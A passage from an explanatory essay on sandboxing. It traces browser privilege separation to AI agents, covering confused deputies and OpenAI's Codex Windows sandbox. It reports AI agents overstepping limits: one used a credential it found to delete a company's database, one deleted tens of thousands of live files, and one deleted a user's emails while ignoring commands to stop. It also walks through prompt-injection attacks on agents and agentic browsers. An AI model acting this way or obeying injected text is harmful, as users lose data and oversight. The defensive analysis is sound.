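6. The permission ends when the renderer process does, often when Maria closes the tab.

Maria never sees a permission prompt, because choosing the letter both identifies the file and authorises the upload. Barth and colleagues credited this "powerbox" technique to an earlier research project, the DarpaBrowser. Dragging a file onto the page also authorises its upload.

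The permission is still wider than Maria intended. The renderer can send the letter to any website, because the broker does not track which site asked for it. But this exposes only one file, whereas Protected Mode exposed all of her files. Barth and colleagues also compared their design with a VMware product that ran Firefox inside a virtual machine. That product completely isolated the browser from the user's files, so people could not upload a photograph or attach a document.

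### Counting the flaws that the sandbox would contain

To estimate how much this division would help, Barth and colleagues took all 129 security flaws fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in.

| | Renderer | Broker | Could not classify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 (67.4%) | 33 | 9 | 129 |
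| Flaws that let an attacker run any code | 38 (70.4%) | 11 | 5 | 54 |

The second row matters more because these flaws let an attacker install malware or steal files. The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 flaws. Of the 11 in the broker, eight arose because the browser passed data to the operating system without checking it properly. Barth and colleagues argued that more sandboxing would not have helped with these eight, since some part of the browser must eventually pass such data to the operating system.

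The count supports their choice of what to put in the sandbox, but it does not measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented. The flaws came from other browsers, and the calculation assumes that attackers cannot escape the sandbox. An attacker with a second flaw, in Windows or in the broker, could still do so. The three researchers also worked for Google at the time. They acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, partly because browser makers report them differently. For example, one entry for Firefox often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs.

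Chromium's developers tested the sandbox more directly with a flaw in the browser itself. After building the sandbox but before the first public release, they learned that a web page could use a feature of XML, a format for structured data, to read the contents of another address. They wrote an attack that tried this. The broker refused the request when the address was a file on the user's disk, but fetched the page when the address was on another website.

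### Separating one website from another

As the XML attack showed, the sandbox of 2008 protected Maria's disk but not her accounts on websites. Browsers separate websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, such as `https`, `mail.example.com` and 443. In Chromium the renderer enforced this policy itself, just as Internet Explorer 6 had enforced its own zones. Attack code that took over the renderer could therefore ignore the policy and obtain every password saved in the browser, as well as the user's cookies for every site. Cookies are the small records that websites use to recognise a logged-in user.

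Barth and colleagues knew this and left it out of their design goals because stricter designs failed on existing websites. The research browser OP gave each page its own compartment but could not handle uploads, downloads or scripts that work across frames, so it could not run Gmail.

Ten years later, people kept more of their private information on websites. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the way processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Through Spectre, a script could read other data in its own process even if the browser had no flaws. Browsers could no longer rely on software checks inside a shared renderer to keep a bank's data from a hostile advertisement on the same page.

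Chrome's solution was site isolation, which Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov describe in *Site Isolation* (2019). Each renderer process handles pages from only one site, and the broker gives it only that site's cookies, stored data and saved passwords. If Maria's webmail page has a frame with another company's advertisement, the advertisement runs in a separate process. Attack code in that process can request her mail cookies, but the broker has a record of which site the process belongs to and rejects the request.

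Deciding what could cross between sites was hard because web pages routinely load images and scripts from other sites, so the broker cannot block all such requests. An attacker could request Maria's bank statement as though it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the statement would already be in the memory of the attacker's process. Chrome therefore inspects each response and withholds web pages and data files when it can confirm their type. It lets doubtful cases through because many websites label their files wrongly, and strict blocking would break those sites. Images, video and scripts from other sites remain exposed.

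Chrome also isolates whole sites rather than individual origins, so `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` can share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that changes a page's origin while the page is open, and isolating each origin would have interfered with them.

Site isolation took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. It increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. Reis and colleagues identified 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that had let one website read another's data, and argued that the new design stops such bugs from exposing data, except in the file types it leaves unprotected. Chrome received nine reports of bugs of this kind in the six months before the release and two in the six months after. These numbers are small and count reports rather than attacks, but the drop is consistent with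 the design working.

Google turned site isolation on for all desktop users in 2018. On Android, Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists it only for sites users log in to. Mozilla began similar work on Firefox in 2018 and started releasing it in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021).

### Polaris and programs that nobody rewrote

Chromium's developers could split their browser in two because they controlled its code. Researchers at HP Labs had tried to get a similar result for programs they could not change. They released a test version of their Windows XP system, Polaris, to a small group in 2005 and an improved one in June 2006.

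Polaris started a program in a separate Windows account that had very few permissions. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file into a folder that this account could reach, started Excel there, and ran a synchroniser that copied any changes back to the original. Excel could always use its own program files, but the only document it could reach was the copy. If the user chose Open from Excel's menu, Polaris replaced the usual window with its own file picker, which ran with the user's full access. As in Chromium, selecting a file gave the program permission to use it.

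Working on a copy avoided the problems that would have come from adding the restricted account to the original file's access control list. Microsoft Word, for example, creates temporary files beside the document it is editing, so it would have needed permission to write to the whole folder. The changed access control list might also have stayed in force after a crash, whereas the copying stopped as soon as the synchroniser did.

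A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet, but not the user's other documents, start-up folder or most of the registry. About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and a few outside the company used the first version of Polaris. The developers reported that viruses had run in several people's restricted programs without harming anything else, and that one executive worked for days without noticing Polaris. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from the developers and includes no comparison group.

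Many games failed under Polaris because it was incompatible with Windows' 3D graphics. Some operations in Cygwin, a set of Unix-style command-line tools, clashed with the way Polaris used access control lists. Spreadsheets that drew figures from other spreadsheets also worked poorly, because the user had opened only one of the files. Polaris also did not limit network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor.

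### What made the browser sandbox workable

Chromium's sandbox encloses the renderer, which needs very little from the computer. The renderer turns web code into a picture, and the broker can supply whatever else it needs. Plug-ins, separate programs that browsers used for video and games, needed more access. The Flash plug-in used the microphone and camera and wrote to the disk to update itself. Chromium in 2008 therefore ran plug-ins outside the sandbox by default, with all of the user's rights, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could still install malware.

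The broker's interface also has to be narrow enough for simple rules to separate safe requests from dangerous ones. A rule against web pages opening local files protected the disk from the XML attack, but no equally simple rule would have protected other websites, because legitimate pages request material from all over the web. Site isolation provided better rules, but it took those five years of work. Each new kind of request also gives attackers another chance to find a mistake in the broker, which has the user's full access.

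The file picker works because the user's ordinary actions show what the program should be allowed to do. Maria has to choose a file anyway, and her choice identifies it when the browser needs it. When one spreadsheet links to another, nobody clicks on the second file, so Polaris had no user action to infer permission from. In such cases, the sandbox's designer must grant access in advance, refuse it, or interrupt the user to ask.

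## What an AI agent inherits, and why its authority is hard to separate from the user's

When Maria attaches her letter to a webmail message, the page can read only the file she chooses in the file picker. When she asks an AI agent to sort out her invoices, it finds the files, programs and accounts it needs without her selecting them. It can do this because its harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, inherited her access when it started.

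### What an unrestricted agent can reach

| Kind of access | Where it comes from | What it means for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The copy of her access token that the harness carries | The agent can read, change and delete her letters, tax returns and photographs |
| The shell, which runs typed commands | The same token | It can run any program she can, download new ones and add entries to her start-up list |
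| Stored credentials | Files and settings that the token can read | It can use passwords and keys that other programs have saved |
| Logged-in browser sessions | Her cookies, if the agent works through her browser | It can open her webmail or her bank without a password |
| Connected services | Permissions she granted when she set the agent up | It can send mail, change her calendar and post messages in her name |

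Ordinary access checks limit the access in the first two rows, so an agent running under a non-administrator account cannot replace system files. The access in the other three rows extends beyond her computer. Windows controls only whether a program may read the file that holds a key. Once the agent has the key, the web service that issued it will usually accept it from any program.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025, can have all five kinds of access. People send it requests through messaging apps, and it can gain abilities by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes programs. Anyone can publish a skill. Microsoft (2026) warned that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls, even though it reads untrusted text, downloads and runs outside code, and acts with whatever credentials it holds.

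According to OpenClaw's documentation, the agent by default runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice for a setup with one trusted operator. They also recommend running it on a dedicated machine or under a separate user account, and advise against signing it in to a personal Apple or Google account or a password manager. Following this advice removes much of the access listed in the table, but also much of what makes a personal assistant useful.

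### Two deletions that no attacker caused

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age reported, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

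Abdelwahab explained in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found a key on the user's machine. Nobody had given it one for this purpose. Railway issues keys that work for a single project, but this one covered everything in the customer's account, so Railway's servers handled the deletion as they would a request from any of the customer's own scripts. When critics wrote that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is a fair description of ambient authority, because any program running under the user's account on that machine could also have found the key.

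PocketOS had written safety rules for the model into the project's settings, but no software outside the model enforced them. A sandbox limited to the project folder would probably have prevented the deletion, provided the key was stored outside that folder. Crane said that the key had nothing to do with the agent's task. Railway later recovered the data. Its web dashboard had always given customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

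The second case happened on Windows in September 2026. A developer had asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to repair software for analysing stock options, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 55,550 files. Only some 7,300 of these were meant to go, and the other 48,218 were live files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent also destroyed the stored history that the developer would have needed to restore the live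 files.

The details come from the developer's post on Reddit, which has since disappeared, so they are less certain than those of the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed the main facts. A hand-written clean-up script could make the same mistake. If the agent had run under an account that could read the live files but not change them, it could still have made the copy, but Windows would have refused the deletions, because it applies the permissions of the real file and not those of the pointer.

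### Comparing four agents with operating systems

Both accidents involved access that the agent did not need for its task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of the usual protections against unnecessary access are present in agents. It treats the language model as an operating system treats a user, as someone who may make mistakes or be tricked, and whose access the system must limit without relying on good behaviour. The harness corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and devices, and a tool call corresponds to a program's request to the kernel.

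The researchers sorted OpenClaw and its imitators into four groups and took the most popular project in each: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite that prioritizes security; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's project that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They then checked each project for the protections an operating system would provide.

| Protection in an operating system | What the four agents had |
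|---|---|
| Separate memory for each process | None. The results of every tool went into one shared context, the text that the model works from |
| Sandboxing | OpenClaw had none by default. Nanobot offered it on Linux only. IronClaw sandboxed the tools it called directly, and NemoClaw the whole agent |
| Permissions for each application | Little. IronClaw had four broad permissions for its tools |
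| Network filtering | IronClaw gave its tools a list of permitted addresses. Only NemoClaw filtered all of the agent's connections |
| A fixed interface to files and devices | Skills could bring their own tools or replace trusted ones. NemoClaw limited which folders they could reach |
| Protected logs | Most agents kept a plain log file that a skill could overwrite |
| Separation of data from instructions | None that was reliable, because current models cannot do this dependably |

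In all four agents, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. Internet Explorer 6 had the same weakness when it enforced its own security zones.

Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks on each agent, running it in a virtual machine that they reset before every test. A monitor inside the Linux kernel recorded whether an attack had changed a file or opened a connection, so the results did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They mostly used default settings, but switched on Nanobot's sandbox because its documentation recommends it.

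| What the attack tried to do | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip extra commands or code into the agent's work | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross between users, skills or stored memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's own code, settings or credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send messages or fetch web pages freely | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tamper with logs or evade auditing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
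| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

IronClaw's total flatters it slightly, because four of the attacks needed features it lacks. One did not apply to Nanobot.

Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it is meant to stop. Only two of the 15 attacks on the code, settings and credentials of the three sandboxed agents succeeded, and Pirch and colleagues traced both to small mistakes. But NemoClaw, which had the most complete sandbox, failed all five tests of separation between users, skills and memory. Its sandbox protected the computer from the agent but did not separate the things inside the sandbox from each other. Two attacks worked on all four agents. One got another user's secret out of the agent, and the other got the agent to send a message to someone it had no reason to contact.

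Some of these results matter less to a person who uses an agent alone, because in 11 of the 16 attacks the attacker was someone with permission to message the agent. OpenClaw's documentation says that anyone who needs protection from hostile users should run separate copies under separate accounts, so several of the attacks tested a protection that its developers had not promised. The other five attacks came through skills, which a lone user may well install. OpenClaw and NemoClaw failed all five, Nanobot failed all four that applied to it, and IronClaw withstood the only one that applied to it.

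The choice of model also mattered. Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, a model with openly available weights. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, a more capable model, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw, but the number on IronClaw fell only from seven to six. They concluded that many of the attacks work regardless of the model. They also noted that they had not reworded their requests to get past OpenClaw's refusals, as a determined attacker would. In one test, IronClaw let GPT-5.5 read a file containing another user's secret, which the model then blacked out in its reply.

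### The browser argument, premise by premise

The case for restricting browsers, from DropMyRights to Chromium, rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The browser's process inherits all of its user's access.
2. Untrusted input can steer the process.
3. The process does not need most of that access.
4. Therefore, the system should take the unneeded access away.

Premise 1 holds for agents but understates the problem, because the key the PocketOS agent found gave it power over a database on someone else's servers.

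Premise 2 is also stronger for agents, because prompt injection can work without a software flaw. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 with tools for reading and writing files, running commands, making web requests and starting automated jobs. Without defences, the agent followed instructions hidden in project files in nine runs out of ten. Goel designed the scenarios to provoke such failures and ran each only ten times, so the figure does not estimate how often real agents go wrong. As the two deletions showed, an agent can also do serious damage without any hostile input.

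Premise 3 is the weak one. A browser's renderer needs the same few things for every page. What an agent needs depends on the request:

| Maria's request | Access the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Find out why a test fails | Her project folder, the shell and probably the internet, to download missing components |
| Clear out old newsletters | Permission to read and delete her mail |
| Summarise the invoices and email the summary | The invoices folder and permission to send mail as her |
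| Renew the car insurance | Her browser, her login at the insurer and her bank card |

No single row needs everything. But a sandbox with fixed limits has to allow for every task she might set:

> access allowed by a fixed sandbox = needs of task 1 ∪ needs of task 2 ∪ needs of task 3 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means everything that appears in at least one of the sets. Over a few weeks, this union comes close to Maria's full access. Limits set for each task would be much tighter, but someone has to work them out beforehand, and Maria and the agent might both be unaware at the start that a failing test depends on a settings file in another folder.

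Even so, some of the access is unnecessary. In another of Goel's scenarios, the agent used the shell in four runs out of ten, although the task required only reading and writing files. The shell could have been removed there without affecting the task. Goel also described a coding agent that needs the shell to run tests and search code. Any command that agent runs can read whatever credentials are within reach, so the credentials have to be removed instead of the shell.

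The last two rows of Maria's table are harder to handle because they require access that belongs to her personally. Chromium's renderer does not need her identity, because the broker uses it on the renderer's behalf. But an agent that renews her insurance has to act as Maria, or the insurer will not deal with it.

One response is to accept this and give the agent exactly the user's rights. Ayende, in *AI Agents Security*, recommends this to companies that add agents to their websites. A shop's agent should see only what the customer could see and place orders through the same checks, so that a customer who tricks it gains nothing. "There is no damage the agent can cause that the user cannot also cause," Ayende writes. A reader replied that an agent can still cause damage that the user would not choose to cause, for example by buying gift cards for a criminal whose instructions were hidden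 in a prompt. Ayende agreed that this is a real problem, but for the customer and not for the shop. That division is reasonable for a shop, but on a personal computer the user is the person who needs protecting, and an agent with all her rights can be tricked into harming her.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing its own legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

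Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in a system folder called SYSX. The staff had given it permission to write to that folder, which also held the billing records. The compiler could also save debugging information to any file the user named, and a user named the billing file. That user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

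Hardy found no good way to fix this inside the compiler. It could not block all output to other folders, because users had good reasons to put files there. It could block output to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list of blocked files. Adding exceptions to the operating system didn't help either. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each change either created a new security hole or broke a program that had worked.

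The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and "no way to keep them apart". It was supposed to use Tymshare's permission to write statistics and the user's to write debugging information, but the operating system checked only whether it had permission from either source. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities, the approach that Miller and colleagues later defended. The user would give the compiler a reference that both identified the output file and carried permission to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler such a reference to it.

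An agent's problem is harder than the compiler's because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user and which they had written themselves, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. Tymshare's remedy also depended on the user and the company having different permissions. The stranger who wrote the document has no account on Maria's computer, so the agent makes every request to Windows under her name.

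Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes a 2026 case in which attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to add an e-mail address they controlled to another person's account, then to send a password reset to that address. The assistant had permission to do both, and a separate check that the address belonged to the account's owner never ran. The article recommends checking, outside the model, that the person in the conversation is logged in as the account's owner. That would have stopped these attackers, but it would not protect Maria from a hostile document, because she is logged in as herself.

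### Two emails that look the same to Windows

Suppose Maria asks her agent to summarise this month's invoices and email the summary to her accountant. One invoice, from a fraudster, contains an instruction to send copies of all the invoices to another address.

1. The harness opens every file in the invoices folder. Windows allows this, because the files' access control lists name Maria.
2. The harness sends the text of the invoices to the model, together with her request.
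3. The model produces a tool call to email the accountant. If the fraudster's line has worked, it also produces one to email the invoices to the other address.
4. For each call, the harness logs in to Maria's mail service with her saved credentials and sends the message.

| What a check could look at | Email to the accountant | Email to the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The harness | The harness |
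| Access token | Maria's | Maria's |
| Files read | The invoices | The invoices |
| Network destination | Her mail service | Her mail service |
| Credentials | Her saved mail login | Her saved mail login |
| Recipient | The accountant | The fraudster |

Windows checks the same token, objects and requested rights for both emails, so any setting that allows the first also allows the second. A firewall can't block only the second either, because both connections go to the same mail server and encryption hides the recipient's address from the firewall.

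Software that can parse email, such as the harness or a broker, can read the recipient's address before the message leaves the computer. But it also needs a way to determine which recipient Maria intended. If she typed the accountant's address into her request, it can simply compare the two. If she asked the agent to reply to each supplier at the address on its invoice, the correct addresses come from the same documents as the fraudulent one.

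The example supports both sides of a disagreement about how far operating-system methods can secure agents. Pirch and colleagues argue that these methods can do a great deal, and that combining the protections the four agents already had would make each of them safer without new research. If a sandbox let Maria's agent see only the invoices folder and her mail service, the fraudster could still get her invoices, but could not get her letter to the bank, install a program or alter the harness. The same kind of limit would have stopped the deletions in September and probably the one at PocketOS.

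The opposing view is that permissions for each file or service do not prevent the harm an agent can do with access it is supposed to have. Pirch and colleagues' own results also support this view. NemoClaw filtered its network connections and blocked an attempt to fetch an arbitrary web page, but it still sent a message to a stranger on request because messaging was part of its job. Pirch and colleagues accept that isolating tools is not enough, and also call for separate contexts and narrower permissions.

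An accident in February 2026 also fits the second view. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it began deleting her emails without approval and ignored repeated commands to stop, until she shut it down at the computer it ran on. Windows Central reported Yue's explanation in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*: the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its context, and her instruction to ask first was lost in the process. Restricting the agent's access to files would have made no difference, since it was working in the mailbox she had connected. A harness that paused for her approval before every deletion would have stopped it, because such a pause does not depend on the model's context.

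A delay like Railway's also limits the damage from a mistaken deletion, but it does little to protect Maria's invoices, because she cannot take back an email once the fraudster has it.

### Agents inside the browser

Some browsers now include an agent that can read pages, click links and fill in forms for the user. When the agent reads the user's webmail and a stranger's website, it puts the text of both into one context, where neither site isolation nor the same-origin policy keeps them apart.

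In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, an analysis of several such browsers. It distinguishes four places where data can be: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, the websites the user is logged in to, and the rest of the internet. Each of the agent's tools moves data between them. Reading a page brings outside text into the conversation, and opening an account page brings in private data. A web request can send data out, even if it only fetches a page, because the address itself can contain the data.

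The most serious attack combined all three. A user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions and opened a page on another site as the logged-in user, because the browser automatically attached the user's cookies. The agent then made a request that sent what it had read to a place the attacker could observe. Trail of Bits compared this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request with the user's cookies. In another test, a hostile page got the agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

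Restricting which sites an agent could contact did not reliably stop the leaks, because Trail of Bits found ways to pass data through permitted sites, including a search engine. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it gave no success rates. The analysis therefore shows that these attacks work on real products, but not how often they succeed.

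For the short term, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies. This prevents the theft of data from logged-in accounts, and also prevents the agent from doing anything useful in those accounts unless the user logs in again there. Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation, and use it to limit the agent's requests:

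| Origins in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | To that site only |
| Two or more | None |

The last row is strict because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output. The rule would stop the attack with the hidden instructions, because the agent could contact only the hostile site once that site's page was in the conversation. It would also prevent much ordinary work. An agent that had looked up a price at one shop could not open another shop's page. Files count as separate origins, so after reading two of Maria's invoices, the agent could not send anything through her webmail, whether copies to the fraudster or a summary to the accountant.

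The rule also fails to stop some attacks within a single site. Trail of Bits took private information from an Instagram account by sending its owner a direct message containing instructions, which the agent followed when the owner asked for a summary. One way to get the information out was to have the agent send it as a reply in the Instagram chat. The extended policy would permit that reply because the hostile message, the private data and the chat all belong to the same origin.

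## Restricted tokens applied to a coding agent

Finding out why a test fails is one of the easiest agent jobs to confine. The agent changes files in one folder, its workspace, and doesn't need Maria's mail, bank account or identity. OpenAI took advantage of this when it built a Windows sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, using the same kind of token as DropMyRights.

Before that, people who ran Codex on Windows had two choices, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (May 2026). They could approve nearly every command, including those that only read a file, or turn on Full Access mode, in which Codex ran every command with all of the user's rights and without asking. Approving each command defeats much of the purpose of an agent, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. In Full Access mode, nothing outside the model can catch a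 mistake.

OpenAI wanted Codex to have the same default permissions on Windows as on other systems. Under that default, commands could read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, and they could not use the internet unless the user allowed it. The limits also had to cover every program a command started, because a single test run may start Python, Git and several other tools.

### Why the existing Windows sandboxes did not fit

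Wiesen's team first looked at AppContainer, which Internet Explorer 10 had used to confine web pages. It suits a program whose developers know in advance what the program will need. Codex's developers could not know this, because the model may try to run a shell, Git, Python, a package manager, or any other program on the computer. Wiesen considered AppContainer's isolation strong but designed for much narrower work.

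Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, can run far more software. It opens a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything on it when the session ends. But Maria's project, tools and settings would be outside the virtual machine, so Codex would have needed a way to bring them in and get the finished work out. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which would have excluded many people. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of a virtual machine for another agent, Claude Cowork, which runs inside one on both macOS and Windows, according to Willison (2026).

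Integrity levels looked more promising. Codex could have run its commands at the low level and relabelled the workspace as low, and Windows would then have blocked writes to everything else. This would not have required an administrator. But the label would have opened the workspace to every low-level process on the computer. If Maria had opened a hostile file in a document viewer running at the low level, the viewer could have altered her source code.

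### A SID that belongs to nobody

OpenAI needed a permission that applied only to its sandbox. Windows lets software create a SID that corresponds to no user or group but can still appear in an access control list. Codex creates one called sandbox-write. No other program's token contains this SID, so Codex can add it to a folder's list without giving any other program access. DropMyRights had no equivalent, so Maria could give a constrained browser a working folder only by opening that folder to the whole Users group.

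Codex then starts each command with a write-restricted token. At DropMyRights' constrained level, Windows checked every request against the restricting SIDs as well as the ordinary ones, so the browser could not even read its own cookies. With a write-restricted token, Windows makes the additional check only for writes:

> read allowed = the token's enabled SIDs allow it
>
> write allowed = the token's enabled SIDs allow it, and its restricting SIDs allow it

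Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)* lists this option as available from Windows XP Service Pack 2, but the ready-made levels that DropMyRights used did not include it.

The first version of the sandbox worked as follows:

1. Codex created the sandbox-write SID.
2. It added an entry to the workspace's access control list that allowed sandbox-write to write, run and delete files. It did the same for any other folders the user had listed in Codex's settings.
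3. It added entries that denied sandbox-write permission to write to three folders inside the workspace: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
4. It started each command with a write-restricted copy of the user's token. The restricting list held three SIDs: Everyone, the current login session and sandbox-write.

Suppose Maria starts Codex in her project folder, and a command tries to write to three files. The table shows simplified access control lists and the result of each check.

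| File | Access control list | Enabled SIDs, including Maria's | Restricting SIDs | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the workspace | Allow Maria to read and write; allow sandbox-write to write | Allowed | Allowed | Succeeds |
| File in the workspace's `.git` folder | Deny sandbox-write permission to write; allow Maria to read and write; allow sandbox-write to write | Allowed | Denied | Fails |
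| Letter to the bank, in another folder | Allow Maria to read and write | Allowed | No matching entry | Fails |

The `.git` folder has an entry that denies sandbox-write, and it inherits the workspace's entry that allows it. Windows checks the denial first and refuses the write. The denial does not affect Maria's own use of Git, because her ordinary token does not contain the sandbox-write SID.

Codex protects `.git` even though it is part of the project. The folder holds the project's history and hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If Maria ran Git herself, the hooks would run with her full access. Codex also protects the `.codex` folder, which holds its settings. Anthropic protects similar files in its coding agent, Claude Code, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more permissions.

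The command can read all three files, including the letter, because Windows does not check the restricting SIDs for reads. Codex therefore avoided most of the faults Margosis had seen in restricted programs on Windows XP. Compilers and test tools can still find their settings and shared components wherever they are stored.

Because the restricting list includes Everyone, a folder that any user may write to remains writable from inside the sandbox. Codex warns the user when it finds such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* recommends removing the broad permission where possible.

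The method also adds entries to the permission lists of real files. Doing this throughout a large project can be slow, and the entries stay on the disk, although they have no effect on other programs. If OpenAI changes what the sandbox allows, Codex may have to go through the lists again.

### Why blocking the network required separate accounts

A command that can read Maria's letter but not change it could still send the letter to a stranger, so OpenAI also wanted to cut commands off from the internet. The first version had to work without an administrator's approval, and adding rules to Windows Firewall generally requires that approval.

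Codex instead changed the command's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Many tools get the address of a proxy, a program that passes on their network traffic, from these variables. Codex set that address to one on Maria's computer where no proxy was running, so the tools' connections failed. It used similar settings to make Git's connections fail, and it put dummy versions of the remote-access tools SSH and SCP where a command would find them before the real ones.

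These measures stopped much of the traffic from ordinary developer tools, but they worked only on programs that followed the settings. Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and wrote that it was not designed to withstand hostile code. Even a harmless program could ignore the settings if it used its own networking code.

Windows Firewall enforces its rules from outside the program, but none of the available rules fitted:

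| What the rule could match | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Maria's account | Block her browser and mail program too |
| `codex.exe`, the harness | Leave the Git and Python processes that it starts unaffected |
| `python.exe` | Block all of Maria's Python programs, whoever started them |
| A port or an address | Block one type of traffic or one destination, for every program |

The sandbox-write SID identified exactly the processes to block, but Windows Firewall cannot match a rule to a SID on a token's restricting list. OpenAI therefore had to run the commands under a different account to block their network access without blocking Maria's.

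The second version therefore creates two local Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account but does not affect the online one. OpenAI calls this version the elevated sandbox, because setup requires an administrator's approval, and calls the earlier one the unelevated sandbox.

Commands still run with a write-restricted token and the same kinds of restricting SID, but the token now belongs to a sandbox account instead of Maria's. This also protects her files better. The sandbox account has permission to read the letter but not to change it, so a write now fails both checks. The commands also lose the automatic access to Maria's other running programs that they would have under her account. Polaris used a separate account for similar reasons 20 years earlier.

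Reading files became harder, however, because Windows by default does not let one user read another's profile, which holds most of Maria's files and the settings for many of her tools. During setup, Codex gives the sandbox accounts permission to read her profile, the Windows folder and the folders where programs are installed. This can take a long time, so it runs in the background while she starts work. If a command later fails because it can't read another folder, she can allow read access to that folder for the rest of the session.

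Codex does not give its sandbox accounts access to a few folders in the user's profile. In February 2026, according to *Commit Graph*, a copy of Codex's log of changes, a developer stopped giving them access to `.ssh`, where people keep the keys they use to log in to other computers. The developer did this for compatibility, since OpenSSH reports a problem if any other account can read those keys. The change also kept the sandbox accounts from reading some of the most valuable files in the profile.

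### From tool call to running command

A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, prepares the computer so that the harness never has to run as an administrator. The setup program creates the sandbox-write SID and the two accounts, creates or checks the firewall rules, and adds the necessary entries to access control lists. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where those accounts cannot read them.

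Suppose the model then asks to run the failing test:

1. The harness, `codex.exe`, runs under Maria's account. It receives the tool call and chooses the offline account, because she has not allowed internet access.
2. It calls **CreateProcessWithLogonW**, which logs in to the offline account and starts a small program there, `codex-command-runner.exe`. This runner has the account's ordinary token, with no restricting SIDs yet.
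3. The runner opens its own token and finds the SID of its login session. It then calls **CreateRestrictedToken** to make a write-restricted copy whose restricting list holds Everyone, that login session and sandbox-write.
4. The runner calls **CreateProcessAsUserW** to start the test with the restricted copy.
5. Any program that the test starts inherits the same token. Windows checks each file request against it, and the firewall blocks outgoing connections because they come from the offline account.

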